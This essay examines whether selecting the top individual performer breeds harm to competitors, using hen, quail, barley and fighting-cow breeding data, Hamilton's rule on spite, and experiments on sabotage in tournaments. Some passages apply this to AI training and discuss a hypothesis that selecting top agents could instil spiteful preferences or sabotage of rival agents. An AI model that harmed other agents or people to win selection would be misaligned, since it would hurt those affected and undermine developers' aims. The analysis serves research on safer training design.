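# Does Selecting the Top Individual Performer Breed Agents That Harm Their Competitors?

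## What does it mean to select the top performer, and what counts as harm?

Animal breeders improve a stock by measuring its members and breeding from the best. This can fail when the animals live together, because an animal's performance then depends partly on how the others treat it. A hen in a shared cage, for example, lays fewer eggs if her cage mates peck her, wound her or keep her from the feed. The hen with the highest egg count may simply be a good layer, but she may also be the one pecking the others. If breeders keep selecting hens like that, they could end up with cages full of peckers and fewer eggs.

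High individual output may come at the expense of cage mates, as Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) write in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, which is too strong as a general statement. In one formerly commercial line, the Dekalb XL, egg output rose over more than 20 years of selection while deaths from pecking and cannibalism among hens with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold, according to *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*. This trend in a single line doesn't show that the best layers did the pecking. The studies collected in *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* disagree. One found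 that hens bred for egg production were more dominant and aggressive than unselected hens, while another found that the hens that used their feed most efficiently were less aggressive.

AI developers sometimes work much as breeders do. They train many versions of an agent, score them and copy the best. If those agents share an environment, this selection may favor agents that harm their competitors, as it can in breeding.

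### Selection and scores

A candidate is any animal, plant or agent being compared. Selection requires heritable differences among candidates, a way to score them, and a rule that gives higher scorers more offspring or copies. A hen's offspring inherit its genes, while copies of a neural network inherit the numerical weights that training produced and often the settings that control the training.

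Truncation selection keeps a fixed top share of the population, such as the best fifth, and discards the rest. Every survivor then has the same chance of being copied, whatever its rank (*Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms*, 2009).

Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and lets the best of them reproduce. Larger tournaments select more strongly, as *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) notes. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, point out that a candidate from the lower part of the population can win only if everyone else in its tournament comes from the lower part too. If the lower part is 80% of the population, one generation of selection shrinks it to 64% (0.8²) with tournaments of two and to about 17% (0.8⁸) with tournaments of eight.

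Population-based training trains many models in parallel. At intervals, it replaces a weak model's weights and settings with copies of a stronger model's, changes the settings slightly, and continues training. In one version from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), each model in the bottom 20% copied one drawn at random from the top 20%, and the program could then multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8.

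Truncation and tournament selection use only the order of candidates' scores. Goldberg and Deb showed that a tournament between two candidates gives, on average, the same result as ranking the whole population and assigning copies by rank. Winning by one egg therefore counts as much as winning by a hundred. A hen that lays 250 eggs can beat a rival that lays 255 either by laying six more or by making the rival lay six fewer.

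A relative score, such as a chess win rate or a place in a race, depends on how rivals performed, while an absolute score, such as an egg count or a weight in grams, does not. Rivals can still lower an absolute score by interfering, as when a pecked hen lays fewer eggs. A breeder who keeps the top fifth of hens by egg count turns the counts back into ranks, whereas one who keeps every hen that lays more than 250 eggs does not. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that developers select on absolute performance where models interact. That advice has its full effect only if it covers the rule for choosing which models to copy as well as the score.

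Individual selection keeps the candidates with the best individual scores, regardless of what they did to others. Group selection keeps or rejects whole groups by their total or average score. In a hypothetical example, four hens in one cage lay 300, 180, 170 and 150 eggs, for a total of 800, and four in another lay 250, 240, 240 and 230, for a total of 960. A breeder using individual selection takes the 300-egg hen first, while one using group selection takes all four hens from the second cage.

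Muir and colleagues put individual, group and multilevel selection on one scale. Each hen's score is her own egg count plus a fraction *g* of her cage mates' eggs. Individual selection sets *g* to 0, group selection sets it to 1, and multilevel selection uses a value in between. With *g* at 0.25, the 300-egg hen scores 425 and the 250-egg hen scores 427.5, so a fairly small weight on the group is enough to reverse their order.

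We can't tell from these counts whether the 300-egg hen hurt her cage mates or was housed with poor layers. Geneticists split her heritable influence into a direct effect on her own egg count and a social effect on the count of each cage mate. A breeder who looks only at the hen's own count doesn't measure her social effect.

### Kinds of harm

Some harm is a side effect of taking more of a shared resource. Muir and colleagues kept their quail 16 to a cage and gave each cage 240 grams of mash once a day, or 15 grams a bird, which was enough if the birds wasted none. A quail that eats 20 grams leaves less for the other 15 birds, but it gains nothing from their hunger.

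Other harm is a means of rising in rank. Sabotage means lowering a rival's score, whether or not doing so raises one's own. Tiokhin and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with scientists, cite focus groups at major research universities in which researchers described misreporting their findings to slow competitors down and delaying reviews of competitors' papers to publish first. The incentive to sabotage exists wherever one person's failure improves another's chances, as when two laboratories want the same grant.

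Research on helping offers a test for telling these apart. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, observe that an elephant's dung benefits the dung beetle, but they do not call this cooperation, because elephants did not evolve to produce dung for its effect on beetles. The equivalent test for harm is whether the behaviour would still benefit the individual if it left the rival unhurt. Overeating would if the food came from somewhere else, but delaying a competitor's review would not. Pecking is harder to classify because it may win a hen room at the trough and, in a breeding programme that compares her with her cage mates, it also holds back the competition.

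An agent may also want to harm others for its own sake. Macé and colleagues define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions, and they include vengefulness and hostility to a particular group. We can call this a spiteful preference to distinguish it from spite in the biological sense. They worry that training might instil such a preference. If a developer keeps whichever agent scores highest, harming the others raises an agent's chance of being kept, so a preference for harm would go along with success and could spread. They present no experiment to support this argument, and they say they are unsure how a system's final goals depend on its training.

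During training, a saboteur and an agent with a spiteful preference might behave identically and earn the same scores. They would differ once harming competitors no longer raised their scores, because the saboteur would then have no reason to continue.

Biologists leave motives out altogether and sort social behaviour by its consequences. The scheme goes back to the British biologist W. D. Hamilton, and West and colleagues give it in this form:

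| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Gains and losses here mean the absolute number of offspring over a lifetime, not the number relative to neighbours. By this measure, most harm is selfish. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) classify holding "super-territories" as selfish. Some theorists had called it spiteful because the animals hold more ground than they need, at some cost to their own breeding. In the reworked model, the extra ground keeps others from breeding, which reduces competition for the holder's own offspring. This benefit outweighs the cost until territories reach their equilibrium size.

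Harmful behaviour is harder to classify in breeding programmes and training runs, because a behaviour can lower an individual's score and still increase its number of offspring. Suppose pecking lowers a hen's own output by 5 eggs and that of each cage mate by 30. Measured in eggs, this looks like spite, because every hen loses. But if the breeder keeps only the best hen in each cage, the pecker may be the one that breeds, and biologists would then call her selfish because they count offspring.

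The everyday sense of spite adds to the confusion. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes evolutionary spite, examples of which are extraordinarily rare, from psychological spite, and remarks that spiteful acts are surprisingly common in humans. An agent could have a psychologically spiteful preference and still belong under selfishness in the table, because the harm it did happened to benefit it.

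### Relatedness

Who suffers the harm matters as well. Relatedness measures how much more alike two candidates are in heritable makeup than two drawn at random. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula

r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄),

where Q is the probability that the two carry the same version of a gene and Q̄ is that probability for a random pair. Suppose a random pair matches 20% of the time. Strangers then have a relatedness of 0, by definition. Clones always match, so theirs is (1 − 0.2) / 0.8, which is 1. Half sisters, who share one parent, would match 40% of the time, and that gives 0.25. This is the standard expectation for half siblings, against 0.5 for full siblings, and *The Female Perspective of Mating in A. femoralis*, a study of a territorial frog, uses both figures. The value can also fall below zero, when two candidates are less alike than a random pair.

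When a hen with a heritable habit of pecking is caged with her own clones, they all peck one another. If the habit does more damage than good, her cage does worse than a cage of peaceful clones. Among strangers, most of her victims do not carry the habit, so she can benefit from it while they are harmed. Half sisters fall between these two cases. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) worked out the general theory and concluded that relatedness should place a limited restraint on selfish competition. Muir and colleagues built a contrast in relatedness into their quail experiment by housing some birds with half siblings and others in cages where no two birds had the same father.

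Because the formula compares a pair with the average, two similar agents don't necessarily have high relatedness. If a population of software agents all descend from one recent parent, any two of them may be nearly identical and still have a relatedness of about 0, since they are no more alike than any other two. Selection can act only on the small differences that remain, and the agents are unrelated with respect to those differences.

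### Harm without intention

Candidates don't need minds to be selected or to harm their competitors. McCullough and Pedersen (2013), in *The Evolution of Generosity*, call natural selection a mindless, physical process. A breeder selects deliberately, but the candidates still don't need intentions. A tall plant shades its neighbours without knowing it has rivals. If a grower saves seed only from the biggest plant in each pot, the next generation may contain more plants that shade their neighbours, and the pots as a whole may do no better.

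There is some evidence that this happens in plants. When the geneticist Charles Goodnight selected for leaf area in the cress *Arabidopsis*, it responded to group selection but not to individual selection. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* interprets this as a sign that the plants had heritable effects on one another, and that genes which enlarged a plant's own leaves tended to shrink its neighbours'.

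Whether selecting the top performer breeds harm therefore depends more on the set-up than on the kind of candidate. The candidates have to be able to affect one another. The translation models that Jaderberg and colleagues trained in parallel could not, because each was scored on its own translations and had no way to worsen another's. Harming others also has to benefit the candidate that does it, either by raising its score or by moving it up the ranking that determines which candidates are copied. And the members of a group have to differ enough that the harm mostly affects candidates without the harmful trait.

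## When does one candidate's gain come at the others' expense?

A barley variety can do well in a mixed plot by taking light and water from its neighbours. The textbook chapter *Associative Effects* describes a 1963 comparison in which the varieties that yielded well in mixed plots did worse when each variety had its own plot, while those that had done poorly in the mixture yielded the most. A breeder who selected the best performers in the mixed plots would have picked the wrong varieties for growing alone.

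Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, developed a theory of selection for cases like this, where candidates affect one another's scores. Geneticists have since used it to predict when selecting the best individuals will make a population worse. The algebra doesn't depend on genes specifically, so it applies equally to copied neural networks.

### Direct and social effects

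In Griffing's model each candidate has a direct effect, D, and a social effect, S, which falls on every group mate. We can measure both from the population average, so a quail with an S of −0.5 grams leaves each cage mate half a gram lighter than an average quail would. In a group of n candidates,

score = population average + own D + the sum of S over the n − 1 group mates + chance.

Chance covers everything that offspring do not inherit, such as an injury or a draughty corner of the cage. A candidate's own S is included in the scores of the other n − 1 members, but not in its own score.

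*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* explains that when the score is survival and hens kill one another by pecking, a hen's direct effect reflects how well she avoids becoming a victim, and her social effect reflects how much she pecks. Geneticists can estimate both without watching any hens, by spreading the members of each family over many cages and looking at the cage mates. If the cage mates of one family's daughters keep dying early, that family probably has a bad social effect. Counting pecks takes far longer, and selecting on the counts ignores heritable differences among the victims.

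The total breeding value, T, combines the two effects:

T = D + (n − 1) × S.

T is how much the average score would change if every member of the population became like this candidate. Each member would then have the candidate's D and receive its S from n − 1 group mates, so T = D + (n − 1)S. Suppose a quail in a cage of 16 has a D of +6 grams and an S of −0.5 grams. Its T is 6 − (15 × 0.5), or −1.5 grams. Another quail with a D of +2 grams and an S of +0.1 grams has a T of +3.5 grams. The first quail will usually weigh more than the second, but a flock of birds like the first would be lighter than average.

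Selection needs differences to work on, and the variance of T measures how much candidates differ in their total effect:

V(T) = V(D) + 2(n − 1) × Cov(D, S) + (n − 1)² × V(S).

V stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Cov(D, S) is the covariance between the direct and social effects. It is negative when candidates with good direct effects tend to have bad social ones, as you'd expect if they get ahead by eating their cage mates' food. It can also be positive, as when an animal that resists infection stays healthy and is less likely to infect its neighbours. Small social effects add up in large groups because V(S) is multiplied by the square of the number of cage mates, which is 225 when there are 15.

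### What individual selection does to the average

A breeder who keeps the highest scorers changes the next generation's average by

intensity × Cov(score, T) / SD(score),

where SD is the standard deviation and intensity is how far above average the chosen parents score, in standard deviations. Both are positive, so the average rises or falls according to the sign of Cov(score, T).

That covariance comes partly from the candidate's own direct effect, which contributes V(D) + (n − 1) × Cov(D, S). The rest comes from its group mates. Their social effects are part of the candidate's score, and if they are its relatives, those effects resemble its own. With relatedness r, each group mate contributes r × [Cov(D, S) + (n − 1) × V(S)], and there are n − 1 of them. Adding everything up and collecting terms gives

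Cov(score, T) = r × V(T) + (1 − r) × [V(D) + (n − 1) × Cov(D, S)].

The lecture slides *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits* describe r as the proportion of selection pressure that acts directly on total breeding value. Among clones, r is 1, so only V(T) is left. A variance can't be negative, so the average can't fall.

When cage mates are unrelated, r is 0 and only the term in square brackets remains. The average then falls if Cov(D, S) is less than −V(D) / (n − 1), which means that each gram a bird's genes add to its own weight tends to go with a combined loss of more than one gram among its cage mates. If the combined loss is less than a gram, the average still rises, even though the cage mates are worse off.

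### The quail figures

Muir and colleagues estimated these quantities for their quail's body weight at 43 days. They recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died before weighing, so the social effects include killing as well as crowding. V(D) was 24.60, V(S) was 1.04 and Cov(D, S) was −1.2, all in squared grams.

With 16 birds to a cage, the total heritable variance is 24.6 − 36 + 234 = 222.6. When cage mates are unrelated, individual selection acts on only 24.6 − 18 = 6.6 of it, about 3%. Each gram of direct gain comes with a combined loss of 0.73 grams among the 15 cage mates (18 / 24.6), so most of what the selected birds gain comes at the others' expense. The correlation between a bird's own weight and its total breeding value is about 0.03, so a breeder can learn almost nothing about a bird's genetic effect on the flock by weighing it.

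Relatedness changes this a lot. The covariance of a bird's weight with its own social effect is

Cov(D, S) + r × (n − 1) × V(S),

and the social effect in the next generation moves in proportion to it. For strangers this is −1.2. For half siblings it is −1.2 + 0.25 × 15 × 1.04, which is +2.7. Harm grows in one case and shrinks in the other, although the breeder follows the same rule and keeps the heaviest birds both times. The table gives the figures for four kinds of cage. They are proportional to the change under individual selection, and the last column is the direct effect plus 15 times the social effect.

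| Cage mates | Relatedness | Direct effect | Social effect on each cage mate | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0 | +24.6 | −1.2 | +6.6 |
| Half siblings | 0.25 | +20.1 | +2.7 | +60.6 |
| Full siblings | 0.5 | +15.6 | +6.6 | +114.6 |
| Clones | 1 | +6.6 | +14.4 | +222.6 |

To turn these into grams we also need the non-heritable variance, which Muir and colleagues put at 124.5. Suppose the breeder's chosen parents are 10 grams heavier than average. If those parents grew up among unrelated birds, their offspring gain 1.5 grams from better direct effects and lose 1.1 grams to worse cage mates, so the average rises by 0.4 grams. If they grew up among half siblings, the offspring gain 1.0 gram from direct effects and 1.9 grams from better cage mates, so the average rises by 2.9 grams, about two thirds of it due to better cage mates.

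As with the pecking clones, a harmful quail caged with relatives tends to have harmful cage mates. They reduce its weight, so the breeder doesn't select it, even without knowing why it is lighter.

These predictions are for a breeder who selects only on each bird's own weight. In the experiment, selection in the half-sibling line also took some account of cage mates' scores, and Muir and colleagues predicted a larger gain for that line. For birds caged with strangers, they predicted a gain of about 0.1 grams per round of selection, and the observed gain did not differ significantly from that.

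The −1.2 is uncertain, though, because Muir and colleagues got it by correcting earlier estimates they believed were biased, assuming the bias was about as large as in another analysis. With these variances, the average among strangers would fall if the covariance were below −1.64, which isn't very far from −1.2. I trust the contrast between strangers and half siblings more than the sign of the small gain among strangers.

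### Harm can grow while the average rises

Among unrelated animals, any negative covariance makes the social effect worse from one generation to the next, but the average falls only if the covariance is more negative than the threshold. When the covariance is between zero and the threshold, as in the quail estimates, the average rises every generation even though the social effect worsens.

In an example from the lecture slides, the same set of genes gives all the possible outcomes, depending on how closely group members are related. The groups have eight members, V(D) is 0.3, V(S) is 0.06, and the correlation between direct and social effects is −0.6. Among strangers, individual selection lowers the average and increases harm. Among first cousins, whose relatedness is 0.125, it raises the average but still increases harm. Among half siblings, it raises the average and reduces harm. The average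 stops falling at a relatedness of about 0.11, but harm doesn't start to shrink until about 0.19.

So a rising average is poor evidence that selection is harmless. Marjanovic, Mulder and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling the co-evolution of indirect genetic effects and inherited variability*, found the same pattern in a simulation based on farmed fish. The fish lived in pairs, and each fish's growth in each period depended on its own growth potential and the weight difference between the two. Under strong competition, the heavier fish grew faster and the lighter one fell behind. The program bred from the heaviest 11% for ten generations. Average weight rose, but the heritable effect of the fish on their partners got worse.

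The simulation began with no genetic correlation between growth potential and competitiveness, so this result does more than repeat the formula. The link seems to come from the growth equation, in which a heavy fish that holds its partner back widens the gap between them and so grows faster. Holding the partner back therefore helped a fish get into the top 11%, even though the genes for doing so had nothing to do with growing well alone.

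Santostefano, Moiron and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect genetic effects increase the heritable variation available to selection*, pooled 180 estimates from 47 studies of 21 species. The average correlation between direct and social effects was +0.26, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This result does not justify assuming that the covariance is usually negative, or that top performers generally harm their neighbours. When the correlation is positive, individual selection also improves candidates' effects on each other, even among strangers. But the pooled traits range from behaviour to body shape, and the estimates varied considerably, so the average is a weak guide to egg counts in a crowded cage, where hens compete for the same trough.

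The same analysis found that the social effect of a single partner accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a trait, but counting these effects over all group mates raised the heritable share from 0.27 to 0.45. Selection on individuals can easily miss this extra variation. Wolf, in *The role of social effects in selection for animal improvement*, points out that if social effects are uncorrelated with direct ones, they contribute nothing to the response to selection on individuals. In that case, selection leaves both the harm and the opportunity to reduce it roughly unchanged.

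### Contests with a winner and a loser

Some scores can't rise on average. In the Aosta region of Italy, farmers enter their cows in the *Batailles des Reines*, contests in which two cows face each other until one backs down. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Every contest produces one of each, so the average is always 0.5.

Whatever raises a cow's chance of winning lowers her opponent's chance by the same amount, so in the model her S is −D. With two contestants, T is D + S, which is 0 for every cow, so V(T) is also 0. Relatedness can't improve the average here because there is no variance in T for it to act on.

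*Genetic correlations of direct and indirect genetic components of social dominance* (Tuliozi, Mantovani and colleagues, 2023) analysed 37,996 such contests among 8,789 cows. A cow's own genes accounted for about 12.6% of the variation in outcomes and her opponent's for about 12.1%. The total heritable share was 0.3%, and the correlation between direct and social effects was −0.99. Because each contest has one winner and one loser, the share must be 0 and the correlation −1, so these two results serve mainly as a check on the method.

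Farmers breed these cows for fighting ability as well as for milk and meat. Between 2000 and 2015, the heritable ability to win rose steadily, while the average win rate stayed at one half. Chest depth and the muscling of the neck and shoulders also increased. Genes for winning were associated with a longer delay before the next pregnancy, more signs of udder inflammation and less milk. The trend in udder inflammation was probably real, but fertility and milk yield showed no clear trend.

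The same applies to a group of game-playing agents that a developer scores by their win rate against one another. Their average win rate is one half whether they are all getting better at the game or all getting better at hindering their opponents. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs an absolute measure, such as results against a fixed opponent from outside the group.

A negative social effect on a win-or-lose score isn't evidence of wider harm. Most of the cows settle their contests by display or brief contact, and the loser is unhurt. Her score is lower because every contest must have a loser.

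The same is true when candidates share a fixed total. If a quail's score were the amount it ate from the daily 240 grams of mash, and the birds always finished the mash, every extra gram for one bird would be a gram less for the rest. Among strangers, this is the borderline case, where the average neither rises nor falls. Fighting over the mash could make the average fall, since injuries reduce weight without giving any other bird more food.

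### What the formula takes for granted

The model adds effects together, so a bird has the same D and S whoever its cage mates are. *Associative Effects* keeps to this case because most of the theory does. In real interactions, the effects can depend on who meets whom. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock has no advantage on average against an even mix of the other players, and does them no harm on average, but the result of any single game depends on the opponent. If paper becomes common, the direct effect of always picking rock becomes negative. In the simulated fish, too, the effect on a partner depended on which of the two was heavier. In such cases, a single social effect for each candidate is at best an average over the partners it had, and it can change when the partners do.

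Group size also has to stay the same. Griffing's *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II* (1968) examined selection in groups of one size for performance in groups of another, and found that neither individual nor group selection could guarantee that the average would not fall. For example, the +6 quail from earlier has a total breeding value of 6 − 0.5, or +5.5 grams, in a cage of two, where it is the better bird. In a cage of 16, its total is 6 − (15 × 0.5), or −1.5 grams.

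How much this matters depends on whether the harm gets diluted. If a bird eats 15 extra grams, the total loss to the others is the same whether it takes all 15 from one cage mate or one gram from each of 15. But an infectious bird may expose every cage mate about equally, so the total harm grows with the number of birds in the cage. The lecture slides distinguish food sharing from infectious disease in the same way. Without dilution, and with V(D) at 1, V(S) at 0.2 and a correlation of −0.6, an animal's total breeding value in pairs has practically no correlation with its total breeding value in groups of 12. A breeder who tested animals in pairs would learn almost nothing about how they would do in the larger groups. If the quail's social effects did not dilute, the average among strangers would begin to fall at 22 birds to a cage.

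The formula also predicts only the next generation. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) notes that selection changes the variances and covariances that go into it. Among relatives, for instance, individual selection most strongly favours genes that help both the bird and its cage mates. Once every bird carries those genes, they no longer contribute to differences between birds. The remaining variation may come mostly from genes that help the bird at its cage mates' expense, which would make the covariance more negative. Among strangers, the quail have little margin for such changes. If selection reduced the direct variance from 24.6 to below 18 and the covariance stayed at −1.2, breeding from the heaviest birds would start to make the flock lighter.

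## When does it pay to pull a rival down?

Some harm helps the actor only by improving its position relative to rivals, unlike eating a cage mate's food. Female satin bowerbirds judge males by the decorated structures they build, called bowers, and males often destroy one another's. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) lists this as an example of sabotage. Wrecking a rival's bower doesn't improve a male's own, but it makes him look better by comparison.

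### Hamilton's rule with a harmed recipient

Biologists use Hamilton's rule to work out when selection favours a behaviour that costs the actor something. The condition is

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Costs and benefits are in offspring. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more satisfies the rule, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1.

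If the behaviour harms the recipient, b is negative, and the left side can exceed a positive cost only if r is negative too. The victim must therefore be less related to the actor than the average competitor is. When such a victim has fewer offspring, the actor's genes make up a larger share of the next generation.

*Developments in the theory of social evolution* (Gardner, 2004) describes how Hamilton came to take this possibility seriously. Many biologists read relatedness as the probability that two animals inherited the same gene from a common ancestor, and a probability can't be negative. In 1970, Hamilton drew on George Price's work to restate his rule with relatedness as a regression slope. The slope measures how well the actor's genes predict the recipient's, relative to the population average, and it can be positive or negative.

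Even strangers have a slightly negative relatedness in a finite population, because the actor is part of the average. Relatedness to the population as a whole is 0 by definition. The actor makes up 1/N of a population of N and has a relatedness of 1 to itself, so its average relatedness to the others must satisfy

1/N + r × (N − 1)/N = 0, which gives r = −1/(N − 1).

This is −1 in a population of two, −0.1 in a population of 11 and close to zero in a large one. Hamilton concluded that spite needed tiny populations, and he described it as the final cause of death for lineages that were already failing.

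### Small populations

Suppose each of N candidates scores 100 and is copied in proportion to its score. One candidate then gives up 1 point to lower a single rival's score by 10. The attacker ends up with 99, and the others' average falls by 10/(N − 1).

| Number of candidates | Attacker's score | Average score of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99 | 97.5 |
| 11 | 99 | 99 |
| 21 | 99 | 99.5 |

The attack gives the attacker a net advantage when there are fewer than 11 candidates, has no net effect at 11, and puts the attacker at a disadvantage above that. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold, since −10 × −1/(N − 1) is greater than 1 only when N is below 11.

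Once attacking rivals has become common, selection maintains it. If each of five candidates attacks one rival and suffers one attack, all of them score 89. A candidate that stopped attacking would score 90, but its victim would no longer lose 10 points, which would raise the other four candidates' average to 91.5. The candidate that stopped would therefore leave fewer copies than average, even though each candidate would score 11 points more if all five stopped.

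Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, worked out the general result for finite populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a rare alternative can't do better. John Maynard Smith had defined this for infinite populations, where one individual's actions can't change the average payoff. Schaffer showed that in a finite population, where they can, a stable strategy raises the player's own payoff and also lowers its competitors' payoffs. This second tendency is stronger in smaller populations.

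The threshold of 11 applies only if the attack hits a single rival. In a larger population, most of the benefit goes to bystanders, who move up relative to the victim at no loss to themselves. Konrad (2000) makes the same point about lobbyists in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* and calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. An attack that takes 10 points from every rival leaves no bystanders, so it is worthwhile for the attacker in a population of any size.

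### Local competition

The relevant N is the number of candidates competing with one another, which may be much smaller than the whole population. Gardner and Stuart West call this the scale of competition.

Suppose a flock of 1,600 hens is housed four to a cage, and one hen lays one fewer egg in order to make a cage mate lay ten fewer. Her three cage mates' average falls by 3.3 eggs, so she gains ground if the breeder compares her only with them. She loses ground if the breeder compares her with the whole flock, because the other hens' average falls by less than a hundredth of an egg.

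In many cases, only part of the competition is local. Gardner uses a parameter, a, for that share. We can apply it to the hens by comparing each one with a weighted average of her cage's average, with weight a, and the flock's average, with weight 1 − a. The attack lowers the cage's average, including the attacker, by 11/4, or 2.75 eggs. The attacker gains an advantage if 2.75 × a is more than 1, so at least a little over a third of the competition has to be within the cage.

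The covariance condition assumes that the breeder compares birds across a large flock. When the breeder instead compares birds within a cage, harmful behavior can spread even though it lowers the performance of the bird that does it.

Bacteria provide a natural example. Many produce bacteriocins, toxins that often kill only members of the producer's own species. Making them takes energy, and in *Escherichia coli* releasing one type can kill the cell that made it. The producer's clones are immune, so the toxin kills only non-relatives. If clones make up a share k of the local group, the producer's relatedness to its victims is

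r = −ak / (1 − ak).

If half the group are clones and all competition is local, r is −1, and a cell that dies releasing its toxin satisfies Hamilton's rule if it kills more than one rival. If only half the competition is local, r is −1/3 and the cell must kill more than three. If all competition is global, r is 0 and no number of kills is enough.

Gardner predicts that spite is most common when relatives make up an intermediate share of the group. When relatives are very rare, little of the benefit reaches the actor's genes, and when almost everyone is a relative, there are few non-relatives to attack. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested this in another bacterium in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*. Spiteful strains did better under local than global competition, and better at intermediate than at high relatedness.

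The bacterial formula also applies when a candidate has copies of itself in the population. If all competition is local, an attack that takes 1 point from the attacker and does 10 points of damage is worthwhile when k, the share of the population made up of the candidate and its copies, is more than 1/11. A lone candidate exceeds that share only when there are fewer than 11 candidates, but a family of copies that makes up a fifth of a population of 100 is well above it. The copies must recognise and spare one another, because if they attack at random, their average relatedness to their victims goes back to −1/(N − 1).

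In some wasps that develop inside other insects, a female and a male egg each divide into a brood of clones, and the two broods compete for the same host. Some larvae, mostly female, develop early, give up their own reproduction and kill siblings of the opposite sex. Gardner suggests that this is an overlooked case of spite.

Biologists disagree about whether to call this harm selfish or spiteful. Robert Boyd argued in 1982 that harm under local competition is often selfish, because the actor benefits when its competitors are weakened. Gardner replies that the negative relatedness already includes this benefit, so the act still counts as spite. The harm spreads under the same conditions whichever label is used.

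### How the selection rule picks the victim

So far, we have assumed that agents are copied in proportion to their scores. Many breeders and developers select by rank instead, and then how much an attack helps the attacker depends on which rival it hits.

In a tournament between two candidates, an attack that lowers the attacker's score by 1 and the opponent's by 10 improves the attacker's margin by 9. This is true whatever the population size, so the attack can help even among thousands of candidates. If a candidate has to attack before it knows its opponent, it has only a 1 in N − 1 chance of hitting that opponent. Its average margin then changes by −1 + 10/(N − 1), so the attack helps on average only when N is below 11, the same threshold as before. Training agents in head-to-head matches removes this protection, because each agent can target its actual opponent. The harmful trait still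 gains nothing when an agent attacks a copy of itself, because a carrier wins either way.

When only the top scorer survives, most attacks don't help the attacker survive. Suppose four candidates would score 100, 96, 90 and 80, and an attack takes one point from the attacker and ten from the victim. The second can attack the leader and win by 95 to 90. If it attacks either of the weaker two, it loses a point and stays second. The third can't win by attacking the leader, because the second would still beat it. The leader has no reason to attack anyone unless luck might change the order. So the argument by Macé and colleagues that harm helps an agent get selected holds only if the victim might otherwise have finished ahead of the attacker.

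If the top two candidates survive, the third can now survive by attacking the second, which drops to 86 while the attacker finishes on 89. Attacking the leader would leave the attacker third. Truncation selection therefore rewards candidates just below the cut-off for attacking rivals just above it.

*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) analyses which opponent contestants sabotage in three-person contests. When there is one prize for the winner, they sabotage the stronger opponent. When the only distinction is a penalty for coming last, they sabotage the weaker one, under standard assumptions about luck. Sabotage can also make a winner-takes-all contest worse at finding the best candidate, because attacks on the favourite tend to even out everyone's chances.

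Field evidence mostly fits this, according to Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey. Bowers suffered more destruction when researchers decorated them with extra berries. In judo world championships, lower-ranked fighters used more illegal blocking tactics, and higher-ranked fighters faced more of them. In British horse racing, jockeys interfered with other horses more often in handicap races, where the better horses carry extra weight. That makes sense if sabotage is most useful in close contests. But in a contest with several rounds, eliminating weak rivals early can help.

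### Sabotage for prizes

Economists have studied the same problem in workplaces, where firms often reward workers for outperforming their colleagues, for example by promoting the best performer. Lazear (1989) argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that when rewards depend on such comparisons, smaller pay differences reduce uncooperative behaviour. In the standard model, a worker increases sabotage until the cost of a little more equals the expected gain, which is the increase in the chance of winning times the gap between the winner's and loser's pay. A larger gap therefore produces more sabotage, but it also produces more effort, so a firm that narrows the gap loses some effort too.

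Firms rarely record sabotage, so the clearest tests come from laboratories. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) reports an experiment with 336 students, in groups of one employer and three workers that stayed together for 30 rounds. The employer chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and the losers'. Each worker then chose how much effort to make, which raised their own output, and how much to sabotage, which lowered the output of both other workers. Both effort and sabotage cost the worker money, and a random number represented luck. In the basic version, the instructions used neutral terms and never mentioned sabotage.

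In this version, sabotage averaged 5.7 units under equal pay and 11.0 with a prize gap. It rose with the gap, as Lazear's theory predicts, but about half as steeply as the model implied. Across the three main versions of the experiment, the widest gap raised each worker's effort by about 21 units and sabotage by about 8, compared with equal pay. Each unit of sabotage hit two people, so the extra sabotage destroyed about 16 of the 21 extra units. Total output still rose slightly, so an employer who measured only output might have thought the prize was working well.

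The theory predicts no sabotage under equal pay, where sabotage cost money and couldn't win anything, so it doesn't explain the 5.7 units observed. Some people may dislike being behind. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe another experiment in which participants on fixed pay spent resources to impair others' performance once they could see how they ranked.

Sabotage also depended on the social setting. Across all contracts, it averaged 9.5 units with neutrally worded instructions. It fell to 7.1 when the instructions described an employment relationship and called the activity "sabotage", and to 4.4 when the group could exchange messages. These groups often settled on high, equal pay. Communication no longer helped in the last round, when the workers had no future cooperation to protect.

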